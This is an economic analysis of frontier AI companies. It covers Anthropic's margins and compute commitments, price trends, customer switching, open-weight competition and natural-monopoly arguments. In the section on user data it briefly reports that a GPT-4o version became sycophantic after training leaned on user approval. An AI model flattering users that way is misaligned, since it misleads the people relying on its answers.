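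Outside estimates were lower partly because they measured something else. PitchBook (2026) inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter from data on Anthropic's computing. That is much closer to the 52% of revenue Anthropic had left that quarter after paying for all its computing than to 85%. Sacra warns that a gross margin cannot be calculated from the ratio of revenue to total computing costs, because those costs include more than the cost of serving customers.

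SemiAnalysis had estimated an inference margin of just over 70% some months earlier. By the economist DeLong's reconstruction, it reasoned that better hardware and software had made each answer far cheaper to produce. The analysts may have underestimated the fall in cost, or the margin may have kept rising.

Revenue per megawatt of computing capacity offers a rough check. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's yearly inference revenue rose from about $16 million per megawatt in 2025 to more than $60 million. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had put the yearly cost of a megawatt at $10–15 million. The margin would have risen from 38% to 83% at a cost of $10 million, and from 6% to 75% at $15 million. An 85% margin is therefore plausible for a developer that secured its computing cheaply, though this is hardly independent evidence, since all these figures come from the same firm.

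The way Anthropic accounts for marketplace sales could also raise its gross margin. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps $20, and the developer spends $15 on computing. If the developer counts the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 85%. If it counts the $20 as a cost of supplying the customer, the margin is 65%. Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each cloud company, so outsiders cannot adjust its margin for these payments.

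### OpenAI's accounts

In 2025, the year OpenAI's leaked accounts cover, Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, according to Bernstein and Cummings. They calculate that these losses per dollar were more than twice Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999, and they treat them as evidence of a bubble. But over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was only 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Its 2025 accounts were therefore a poor guide to its next year, and OpenAI's may be an equally poor guide.

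OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, which implies a gross margin of 43%. Dubach gives a lower "adjusted" margin, which fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Neither figure can be compared directly with Anthropic's 85% to judge how much more OpenAI's technology costs to run, if it does cost more. The periods differ, and the two companies may separate the cost of serving customers from other computing costs differently. OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, and one of the SemiAnalysis analysts said that the cost of serving them lowers its margin.

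Anthropic has probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue since the start of 2026. OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to reporting by *The Information* that Augment Pulse cites, compared with Anthropic's $4.7 billion. OpenAI's revenue would have had to triple by the third quarter to keep up. Without full accounts for 2026, it is unclear whether Anthropic's improved finances reflect an industry-wide improvement or the success of its own models.

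### Promises that outlast the customers

Anthropic's largest obligations are still to come. It has committed $895.4 billion, about 13 years' revenue at its third-quarter rate. Rijo reports that the payments will be made over about two decades and that Google's cloud business alone will receive around $121.3 billion. A further $161 billion is for five-year leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom. Spread evenly, the leases would cost $32 billion a year, about four-fifths of the rate at which Anthropic was spending on all its computing in the third quarter.

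Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft even if the seats are empty. Anthropic usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months before it gets the capacity, so it has to guess how many customers it will have by then.

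Some of the commitments are more binding than others. Tully examined seven agreements worth $630 billion in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. It can leave some agreements, including its contracts with SpaceX, at 90 days' notice. SemiAnalysis found the total reassuring compared with OpenAI's position in 2025, when OpenAI had promised $1.4 trillion on revenue of about $20 billion a year, or 70 years' worth of revenue.

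Anthropic also has time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If its computing costs doubled from their third-quarter level, its revenue stopped growing and its other costs stayed the same, apart from the donations, it would lose about $8 billion a quarter. Its money would then last a little over four years. That scenario is severe, but Anthropic is planning for far more than twice its current capacity, so a long period without growth would still be dangerous.

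The leases will also make Anthropic's profits harder to interpret. The company records computing bought as a service as an expense when the capacity becomes available, but its accounts treat directly leased equipment more like an investment and spread the cost over time. If Anthropic records part of that cost as interest, its operating profit will rise even though it pays as much as before.

### Recovering the costs and justifying the share price

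Even if Anthropic covered its costs, whether it was a good investment would depend on the price investors paid. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed a flotation of 825 million shares at $70–78 each. The company was selling about 801 million of them, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. In late October, Tully reported that investors expected the flotation to value the company at $1.8–2.0 trillion.

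By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had by then raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used up only about $10 billion. A 10% return on everything it had raised would require a profit of about $14 billion a year. A 10% return on $2 trillion would require $200 billion a year if profits never grew. Early investors could therefore do extremely well while those who bought at the flotation lost money.

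Investors who buy at a $2 trillion valuation are counting on growth. If they require a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends, the company must be worth $2.9 trillion after four years. If investors then pay 25 times its yearly profit, it would need to make $117 billion a year. At a net margin of 20%, that would require almost $590 billion in yearly revenue, between eight and nine times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

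PitchBook similarly estimated that, to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50–60% a year from the third-quarter rate to reach that range. Anthropic has recently grown much faster, but few companies of that size have sustained even 50–60% growth for so long.

If investors expected Anthropic to earn only a normal return on everything it has invested and will invest, the company would be worth roughly what they had put in, or about $200 billion including the proceeds of the flotation. A valuation of $2 trillion means that they expect excess returns worth about $1.8 trillion today. Justifying that valuation would take much more than recovering the cost of the models. The excess returns could come from better models, customers who find it hard to leave, or computing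 secured cheaply before prices rose. Anthropic would not have to be the only seller to earn them, but it would have to keep some advantage that competitors could not quickly remove.

### Scarcity, a temporary lead or lasting power

Competition would push down an inference margin of 85% if many sellers offered identical models and had plenty of spare computing capacity, so Anthropic evidently has some market power. It is less clear how much of the margin comes from its models and how much from the shortage of computing capacity, which prevents any rival from serving everybody.

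The third quarter suggests that the computing shortage matters a great deal and can hurt a developer as well as help one. While computing is scarce, developers can charge more for tokens, but Anthropic had to pay much more for the extra capacity it needed. If a megawatt continued to bring in $60 million a year and its cost rose to $25–50 million, as Dylan Patel thinks it might by 2028, the inference margin would fall to 17–58%, and the suppliers of computing would get the difference.

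Anthropic's lead in some kinds of work probably explains part of the margin too. Lorica found that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers evidently pay for the newest models, as they would in Aghion and Howitt's account of temporary monopolies. The SemiAnalysis analysts expect OpenAI to be unable to avoid competing on price while Anthropic charges a premium. But Anthropic's prices are also under pressure. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

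The evidence of lasting market power is weaker. The same group of customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier, which shows that they found more uses for the product, but they may still find it easy to leave. Despite its high inference margin, Anthropic has not earned an excess return so far because it has spent that margin on research and growth. This fits competition among a few companies better than a secure monopoly, which would have less need to spend so heavily on its next model.

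Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to make AI developers publish how many tokens they process, what they earn and spend per token, and how much of their contracted computing they have received and are using. Oil companies already have to publish their production, average prices and average costs per barrel. With similar figures from Anthropic, investors could see how its price per token changes as cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If the price falls about as fast as the cost, the shortage of computing was probably responsible for much of the margin. If the price holds while rivals also have computing to spare, customers must have another reason to stay.

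## What prices and customers' choices show

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on which price one means. The cost of reaching a given score on a test has plunged, but the price that a developer lists for a particular model usually barely moves. Some companies have seen their AI bills rise so fast that they have looked for cheaper suppliers. The falling cost of reaching a given score attracts the most attention, but list prices and customers' bills have more to do with whether developers can recover their costs.

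### Three prices that people confuse

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

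The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. That would fit Aghion and Howitt's account of temporary monopolies. Another possible explanation is that engineers find the easiest savings first.

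Other methods give slower falls in price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with the benchmark scores of hundreds of models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the listed price per token of the same model fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. But new models tended to be more capable for about the same price, so the price adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10–59%. Zhu finds no further fall in the first seven months of 2026.

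Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall is a fall of 92%, far more than Zhu's 40%. They look for the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu follows the whole range of models on sale, including many that a buyer seeking the lowest price would not choose. Roodman and Bye also measure the cost of a whole answer, so their estimate includes savings from shorter answers as well as cheaper tokens. Both estimates depend on benchmarks, and some models may have been trained on the benchmark questions. When Zhu leaves out six benchmarks that show signs of this, the yearly fall shrinks to about 30%, and in two of the three versions of the calculation it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

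In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected more than two years of prices from the model marketplace OpenRouter. The list prices of leading models fell sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024 and then settled, although the models kept improving. Developers of closed models, whose parameters are not public, mostly kept each model at its launch price and sold the next one for about the same. For example, Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

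Prices for the most capable models rose in April 2026. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6, after allowing for a change in how the model divides text into tokens. Both companies also moved large business customers from heavily discounted plans to the list price, so an index of list prices like Zhu's would understate the increase for those customers.

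What a customer spends on a task depends on the number of tokens as well as their price. If the price per token halves but a model uses four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task, adjusted for capability, has fallen. In the longest series, the estimates range from a fall of about 46% a year to a more than fourfold rise, partly because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026.

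The cost also varies widely between models. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that a coding task costs more than $4 with the most capable models of mid-2026 and less than 50 cents with a cheaper one.

Total bills have grown because customers use AI for more work and because developers have changed how they charge. The Decoder's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic* describes work that used to cost $200 a month under a flat subscription but can cost several thousand dollars when the customer pays by usage. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget early in the year, according to Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic*.

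Customers have mostly used lower prices to buy better models. On OpenRouter, the average price paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million tokens of input and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of output. Demirer and colleagues found that the capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the same year. A developer can therefore keep charging about the same per token only if it keeps improving its models, because last year's capability becomes almost free.

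### Lower prices can come with higher margins

Falling prices don't show that developers have little market power if their costs have fallen too. In the earlier Cournot example, four firms with a marginal cost of 40 charged 60, for a gross margin of 33%. If better chips and software cut the marginal cost to 10, the firms would charge 36. The price would fall by 40%, but the gross margin would rise to 72% and each firm's profit before fixed costs would rise from 400 to 676. Even a monopolist would lower its price, from 90 to 75, because it could profitably serve customers who were not willing to pay 90.

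OpenAI's largest price cut of 2026 seems to have been partly due to lower running costs. OpenAI lowered the prices of its GPT-5.6 models by 20–80%, and Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* links the cut to OpenAI's findings on how GPT-5.6 had made its own operation more efficient. If the cost of running a model falls by 80%, the developer can cut its price by 80% and keep the same percentage gross margin. But it would earn 80% less gross profit per token, so it would need to sell five times as many tokens to cover the same development cost.

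Prices may also fall because investors are covering part of the cost. In *Anthropic vs OpenAI AI Coding War*, the software engineer Ahmed (2026) calls the competition over coding tools a "subsidy phase". If so, cheap subscriptions are an investment in future customers, and their price is a poor guide to what those customers will eventually pay.

Prices have to be compared with costs. Anthropic's inference margin appears to have more than doubled since the end of 2025, while the price of any given capability kept falling by Epoch AI's measure. This makes it unlikely that a price war has already pushed prices down to marginal cost.

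### OpenAI and Anthropic compete for programmers

The most open price competition of 2026 has been over programming tools. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that many companies switched to Anthropic's Claude Code between the end of 2025 and early 2026, often from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the start-up Cursor. OpenAI then tried to win customers for its own tool, Codex.

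| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April | Cuts the price of Codex, by 50% on one analyst's account, but launches GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4 | Launches Opus 4.7 at about 1.4 times the price of Opus 4.6 |
| May | Offers two free months of Codex to businesses that switch | Raises Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until mid-July |
| By mid-August | Cuts GPT-5.6 prices by 20–80% | Launches Opus 5 at half the price of its best model, Fable 5 |

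Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that OpenAI was trying to erode Claude Code's margins. OpenAI's May offer was open for 30 days, and Anthropic answered it within hours, according to *The Agentic Pricing Wars* (Vaughan, 2026). A 50% higher limit for the same fee cuts the price of each unit by a third, but only for customers who use the whole allowance. OpenAI's two free months would cut a new customer's first-year bill by a sixth. Neither company had to lower the list price of a model, so customers who already paid by the token gained nothing.

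In the same week, Anthropic also began charging subscribers through a separate credit meter when they used Claude with other companies' agent tools, a step that a company afraid of losing its customers would probably have avoided. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports angry replies from users, some of whom claimed to be switching to Codex. Computing was scarce, and the meter may have been a way to ration it.

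It is difficult to tell how many customers switched. Ahmed reports figures from the payments company Ramp showing that 34.4% of American businesses paid for Anthropic's products in April and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's, the first month in which Anthropic led. But a business can pay for both, so the figures measure adoption rather than switching, and they predate the May offer. Bratton later found that Claude Code's dominance was "hard to shake", even though the move to usage-based pricing had sharply raised its customers' costs.

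Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) says that by August rising bills were pushing companies to limit their use of AI and look for cheaper models, and that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek were gaining users from Silicon Valley to Europe. OpenAI's 80% price cut applied to Luna, its cheapest model.

The price war has done limited damage so far. Discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue. In Bertrand's model, Anthropic would have lost every customer at OpenAI's first discount unless it matched the lower price on everything it sold. But the shortage of computing alone could have prevented such a loss, so it's unclear from the price war how many customers would leave for a small saving if both companies had spare capacity.

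### How much customers respond to price

Economists measure customers' response to price with a price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price changes by 1%. Bertrand's result requires an extremely large elasticity, because in his model the smallest discount wins every customer.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, finds that across models, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic retain pricing power for important work. The comparison can't establish that, because more expensive models are usually better. Customers might choose an expensive model for its quality and still leave if its price went up.

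Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and more than 20 companies offer some of them on OpenRouter. If one host cuts its price and another does not, model quality cannot explain why customers switch between them. The researchers used 32,539 daily observations and controlled for speed, delays and lasting differences between hosts. They estimate an elasticity of −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. Without the controls for model and host, the estimate is −0.55.

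These hosts are about as close as the AI industry comes to the owners of the identical springs in Bertrand's example. Yet a host that cuts its price gains only modest extra business, and prices for the same model vary widely. Some hosts are faster or more reliable, and some customers may not want their data to pass through a particular company or country. But OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so the estimated effect of a price cut reflects the software's choices as well as customers'.

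The estimate probably understates how much customers respond to price in the long run. Customers who ignore a price cut this week may still compare prices before they build their next application. If a firm has spare capacity and sets its most profitable price, its gross margin equals 1 divided by the elasticity, ignoring the minus sign. An elasticity of 10 would imply a margin of 10%, while an elasticity of 1.11 would imply a margin of 90%, which hosts with 20 competitors are very unlikely to earn.

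The estimate also does not apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues had to leave out closed models because every host charges nearly the same price for them, usually under contract with the developer. If Anthropic could supply as much as it liked, an inference margin of 85% would correspond to an elasticity of about 1.2. But during a shortage, a company can charge that much even to customers who are quite sensitive to price.

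Lower prices raise total spending across the market only if the market's elasticity is greater than 1. Demirer and colleagues think it is below 1 in the short run, because much of what one host gains comes from other hosts. Narayanan and Kapur's example, in which the price halves and use triples, is therefore unlikely to happen within weeks. It could still happen over years as companies find new uses for AI, and the rapid growth in tokens suggests that something like it has happened.

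### What customers do when a better model appears

If customers care more about quality than price, a developer risks losing them to a rival's next release. The economist Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for this effect on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues extended the work. They plotted the use of the leading models for about 20 days before and after each major launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast rather than especially capable, had launched earlier that month and seemed to attract new use without taking much from other models.

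This is evidence that models are not interchangeable, and it suggests that a developer's new model mostly replaces its own previous one. The method is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Other events in the same weeks may have affected the results, and the data would miss customers who take three months to switch.

Over longer periods, market shares have changed a lot. Anthropic's models handled about half of OpenRouter's tokens at their peak in early 2025. Google reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then took a large share from both after launching a cheap coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of all use, and none of them existed in February. Total use was growing quickly, so a developer could lose share without losing many customers, because new work went to competitors.

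MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that, surprisingly, older models often keep their users on OpenRouter, where changing models takes very little effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, kept substantial use after Claude 4 Sonnet arrived at nearly the same price. Customers may stay because testing a new model is expensive, or because they built their applications around how the old one behaves.

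Larger companies mostly rely on one model, even when they use several. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud, where the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models gave more than 90% of their work to one of them, which the researchers take as a sign of experimentation. The data don't show how often firms switched between developers, because nearly all the popular models on Microsoft's service at the time came from OpenAI.

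Customers also choose different developers for different work. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score about 3,300. On OpenRouter, programming, health and marketing each score between 3,000 and 5,000, while the score for all uses together is much lower. This supports the view of Sevilla and colleagues that specialisation could protect several developers at once. But the leaders change often. Programmers favoured Anthropic until xAI's coding model arrived, so a lead in one speciality may not last much longer than a lead in general ability.

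OpenRouter's customers are mostly small companies and app developers, and the service is designed to make switching between models easy. These customers probably switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would. If even they often stay with the same model, an AI company's larger customers are unlikely to leave over a small difference in price.

### Open-weight models at a tenth of the price

After DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, companies no longer had to buy that level of ability from a closed developer. Zhu's index fell sharply in February, and R1 accounts for about a third of the drop. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 20% in mid-2025.

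Its success didn't lead to a steady rise in the use of open models. Monthly figures from Demirer and colleagues show the open share of tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December, though their introduction puts it below 30% throughout. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score.

Open models' share of spending must have been far smaller than their share of tokens. If the average open token cost a tenth as much as a closed one, a quarter of the tokens would have accounted for only about 3% of spending, and 45% for less than 8%. These figures leave out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. Even so, closed developers kept most of the revenue at ten times the price, which they could not have done if customers cared only about benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues suggest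 that the scores miss real differences in ability, or that customers worry about privacy, support and reputation.

Open models have remained behind the frontier, by about six months according to Goldstein and Salib and about four according to Nicolas. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail it by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the performance gap closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

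The same report gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's top model scored 1,503, OpenAI's 1,481 and DeepSeek's 1,424. The usual formula for such ratings implies that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61%. Such small gaps would hardly justify a tenfold price difference for everyday questions. They may widen on long tasks, where one mistake can spoil hours of work.

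The leading developers themselves have driven much of the fall in prices. Two of the three largest monthly falls in Zhu's index followed the arrival of small, cheap OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini and nano in May 2025, and GPT-5 mini and nano in September). The economist Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are less of a threat than they appear, since frontier developers are also making older levels of ability cheap. At the initial rate Roodman and Bye estimate, the price of a new ability falls by about 88% in six months, so a customer who can wait that long saves about as much as one who chooses an open model today.

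This protects a developer's sales better than its margins. OpenAI can keep a customer by offering Luna at a very low price, but it then earns very little from each request. More developers can now make such offers. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years.

*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models how a closed developer should respond to a cheap open alternative. In the model, customers with undemanding work take the open alternative, while those who gain the most from AI stay with the premium product. The developer does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers. The price cuts of summer 2026 roughly fit this pattern. The steepest was on OpenAI's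 cheapest model, and Anthropic offered a new model at half the price of Fable 5.

Open models can hold down prices in this way even if few customers use them, because a customer who could leave can ask for a discount. Developers' earnings then depend on how much work needs a model that nobody offers cheaply yet. By late 2025, most customers on OpenRouter had already decided that they could do without the most capable models, at least for most of their requests. Nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best available scored above 0.7. On average, programming used the most capable models and translation the least capable.

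## Whether the frontier is closing to new competitors

Whether a developer needs a monopoly to earn back its investment is a separate question from whether it will get one. The likelihood of a monopoly depends on how much a rival has to spend to keep up and on whether a lead tends to grow or shrink.

### When one developer is cheaper than two

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply a quantity Q more cheaply than several could. Suppose a model costs F to train and each unit of inference costs c. One firm then spends F + cQ, while n firms that each train a model spend nF + cQ in total. The single firm spends less however small F is, so almost any software market passes this simple version of the test. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania, who thinks AI may be a natural monopoly, accepts that competition wastes little when the fixed cost is low.

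High fixed costs do not always keep competitors out, as Goldstein and Salib point out. In their example of a ping-pong-ball factory, once the factory is at capacity, a second firm may be able to build another more cheaply than the first firm could. Inference can also reach a capacity limit. In a hypothetical example, training costs $10 billion, and each developer has contracted in advance for enough computing to serve 20 billion units at $1 each. Beyond that, it must rent computing at short notice for $2 a unit.

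| Units sold | Total cost with one developer | Total cost with two equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 30 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 40 billion | $70 billion | $60 billion |

At 40 billion units, the second developer saves more on computing than it spends on training its own model, so the market is no longer a natural monopoly. Anthropic paid a premium for computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. But the example assumes that the second developer brings cheap computing of its own. If the world has only enough cheap computing for 20 billion units, two developers selling 40 billion would together spend $80 billion, and a single developer would again be cheaper. A single developer that foresaw the demand could also have signed a larger computing contract.

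Rising inference costs are therefore a weak defence against natural monopoly in the long run. Inference alone does not seem to favour a single seller, since more than 20 companies run some open-weight models that they did not have to train. Training makes one developer cheaper than two, but in practice it matters how much a second developer adds to the total cost. In the table, a second developer adds a third at 20 billion units. If computing cost $1 a unit at any volume, a second developer would add less than 5% at 200 billion units.

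### Why some scholars expect concentration

Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) bases its case on economies of scale and on data, which the first company in a market can collect from real customers before anyone else. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman later described how a small lead could become impossible to overcome. As Goldstein and Salib summarize it, the leaders raise money for training runs that competitors won't risk matching, release the models cheaply or for free, and train the next models on data from the users they attract.

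Korinek and Vipra put more weight on the growth of training costs, which had roughly tripled each year. A market of a given size can therefore support fewer and fewer developers. For example, if customers pay developers a total of $40 billion a year above running costs, and each developer needs $10 billion a year for new models, the market can support four developers. If the cost of new models then triples every year while this income only doubles, the market can support two developers after one year and one after two years. If the income quadruples every year instead, it can support five and then seven.

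Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 whether costs or revenue would grow faster. At Anthropic, revenue has grown faster. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), its spending on computing and infrastructure fell relative to revenue, from more than ten times revenue in 2023 to 1.6 times in 2025 and 58% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures include the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic may be an exception.

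Scarce inputs could also favour the companies that already have them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia supplied 98% of the graphics chips in data centres in early 2024. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and talented colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. Links with hyperscalers are another risk. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building models of its own, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

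### Is the cost of entry small beside demand?

Goldstein and Salib reply that training a model is expensive, but cheap relative to the demand the model can serve. They speculate that training GPT-5 cost $1 billion and that answering ChatGPT users' requests cost perhaps $5 billion, compared with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. On those figures, splitting the same demand with a second developer would raise the total cost by only a sixth, because only the training would be duplicated.

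OpenAI's leaked accounts lead to a very different answer. In 2025 the company spent about $19 billion on research and development and $7.5 billion on serving customers. A second developer with the same research budget would add more than 70% to that combined cost. The estimates differ so much because the $1 billion figure is meant to cover the training of one model. Korinek and Vipra note that such figures usually count only the final training run and omit the trial runs needed to find a workable design. Such figures also omit most researchers' pay and all failed projects. At Anthropic, if the 85% inference margin is right, training and research used about twice as much computing as customers did in the second quarter of 2026.

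Some of this spending results from competition, since a developer with no rivals could improve its models more slowly. The economist John Sutton called such costs endogenous sunk costs, meaning that firms choose how much to spend on quality to win customers from one another. If every developer spends a third of its revenue on research, doubling the size of the market doubles research spending but doesn't necessarily add developers. Sutton's theory therefore weakens Goldstein and Salib's argument that a growing market makes entry easier, but it predicts that a handful of firms will persist rather than just one.

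The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of how many frontier developers customers can already support. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and nearly broke even. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss 24 times as large as Anthropic's, according to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. That would put OpenAI's loss between $13 billion and $14 billion, although the companies' accounting differs. Customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs but less than half of OpenAI's. Goldstein and Salib may still be right about a much larger market later, but the fixed cost is not yet small relative to demand.

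### The price of following

Even if few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, many might be able to match those models later. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that quickly, building a second line would soon have wasted very little money.

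At that rate, a model that costs $10 billion to train today would cost $5.9 billion in six months, $3.5 billion in a year and $1.25 billion in two years. These savings are large but slow compared with the few months in which a frontier model earns most of its money. The frontier also moves: if the leader's spending triples each year, a company that stays six months behind pays about $3.4 billion when the leader pays $10 billion. A year later, it has to pay about $10 billion to stay six months behind.

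A follower can save much more by accepting a slightly worse model. Performance improves slowly as developers add computing, a pattern researchers describe with a power law. If each tenfold increase in computing cuts a model's errors by 11%, a company that spends a tenth as much on computing as the leader gets a model that makes only about 12% more errors. The leader then has to find customers who care about that difference.

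Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In late 2024 it reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. GPT-4, a weaker model from the year before, had cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. Both figures exclude the cost of the research behind the training methods, and other developers can now copy DeepSeek's method.

To stay in business, a company has to match each new generation of models while customers still want it, not just copy V3, and the research behind that generation may not be public. According to Korinek and Vipra, AI companies shared findings about model design quite freely until the release of ChatGPT and much less afterwards. Followers have nonetheless stayed within months of the frontier, which limits how long a leader can charge a premium. There can therefore be very few companies at the frontier even when many are just behind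 it.

### Do users make a model better?

The argument about user data is weaker than it used to be. Unlike Facebook's users, people who use ChatGPT gain little directly from one another. They do give the company data, but Goldstein and Salib think developers now need much less of it because they rely on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a hard problem whose answer is easy to check, such as one in mathematics. When an attempt succeeds, training makes the model slightly more likely to reason that way again. Progress then depends on good problems and good virtual environments for the model to practise in.

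Data from users can also do harm. Goldstein and Salib mention a version of GPT-4o that became sycophantic because OpenAI relied too much on users' approval when training it. Korinek and Vipra, who worry more about concentration, also say that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can help a company that is behind if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the last.

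But reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make entry cheaper. Korinek and Vipra observe that generating artificial data replaces data with computing, and running millions of practice attempts does the same. A newcomer no longer needs a billion users, but it needs more chips and more engineers to design the problems. User data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, though they suspect the developer would have to pay that person as a teacher.

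Consumers' habits may protect a leading company more than their data does. tmychow compares chatbots with web search, where people choose one service and stay with it, and where only two companies, Yahoo and then Google, have been dominant. By that reasoning, ChatGPT should have been hard to dislodge. Pejic reports that it still dominates the consumer market but its lead is shrinking dramatically. Google can offer its own chatbot to people who already use its search engine and phones.

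### Who has joined the frontier and who has left

The number of companies at the frontier has gone up and down since 2023. Meta was the latest to reach it, in October 2026, with its Muse Wonder model, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. The lists below come from writers who use slightly different standards for what counts as the frontier.

| Date | Companies at the frontier | Source |
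|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI, with a significant lead | Korinek and Vipra |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta | Korinek and Vipra |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and perhaps xAI | Goldstein and Salib |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Patience |

OpenAI's early lead did not last. Within a year, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three 17 months after it was founded, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, also overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017 after its researchers invented the design behind today's language models.

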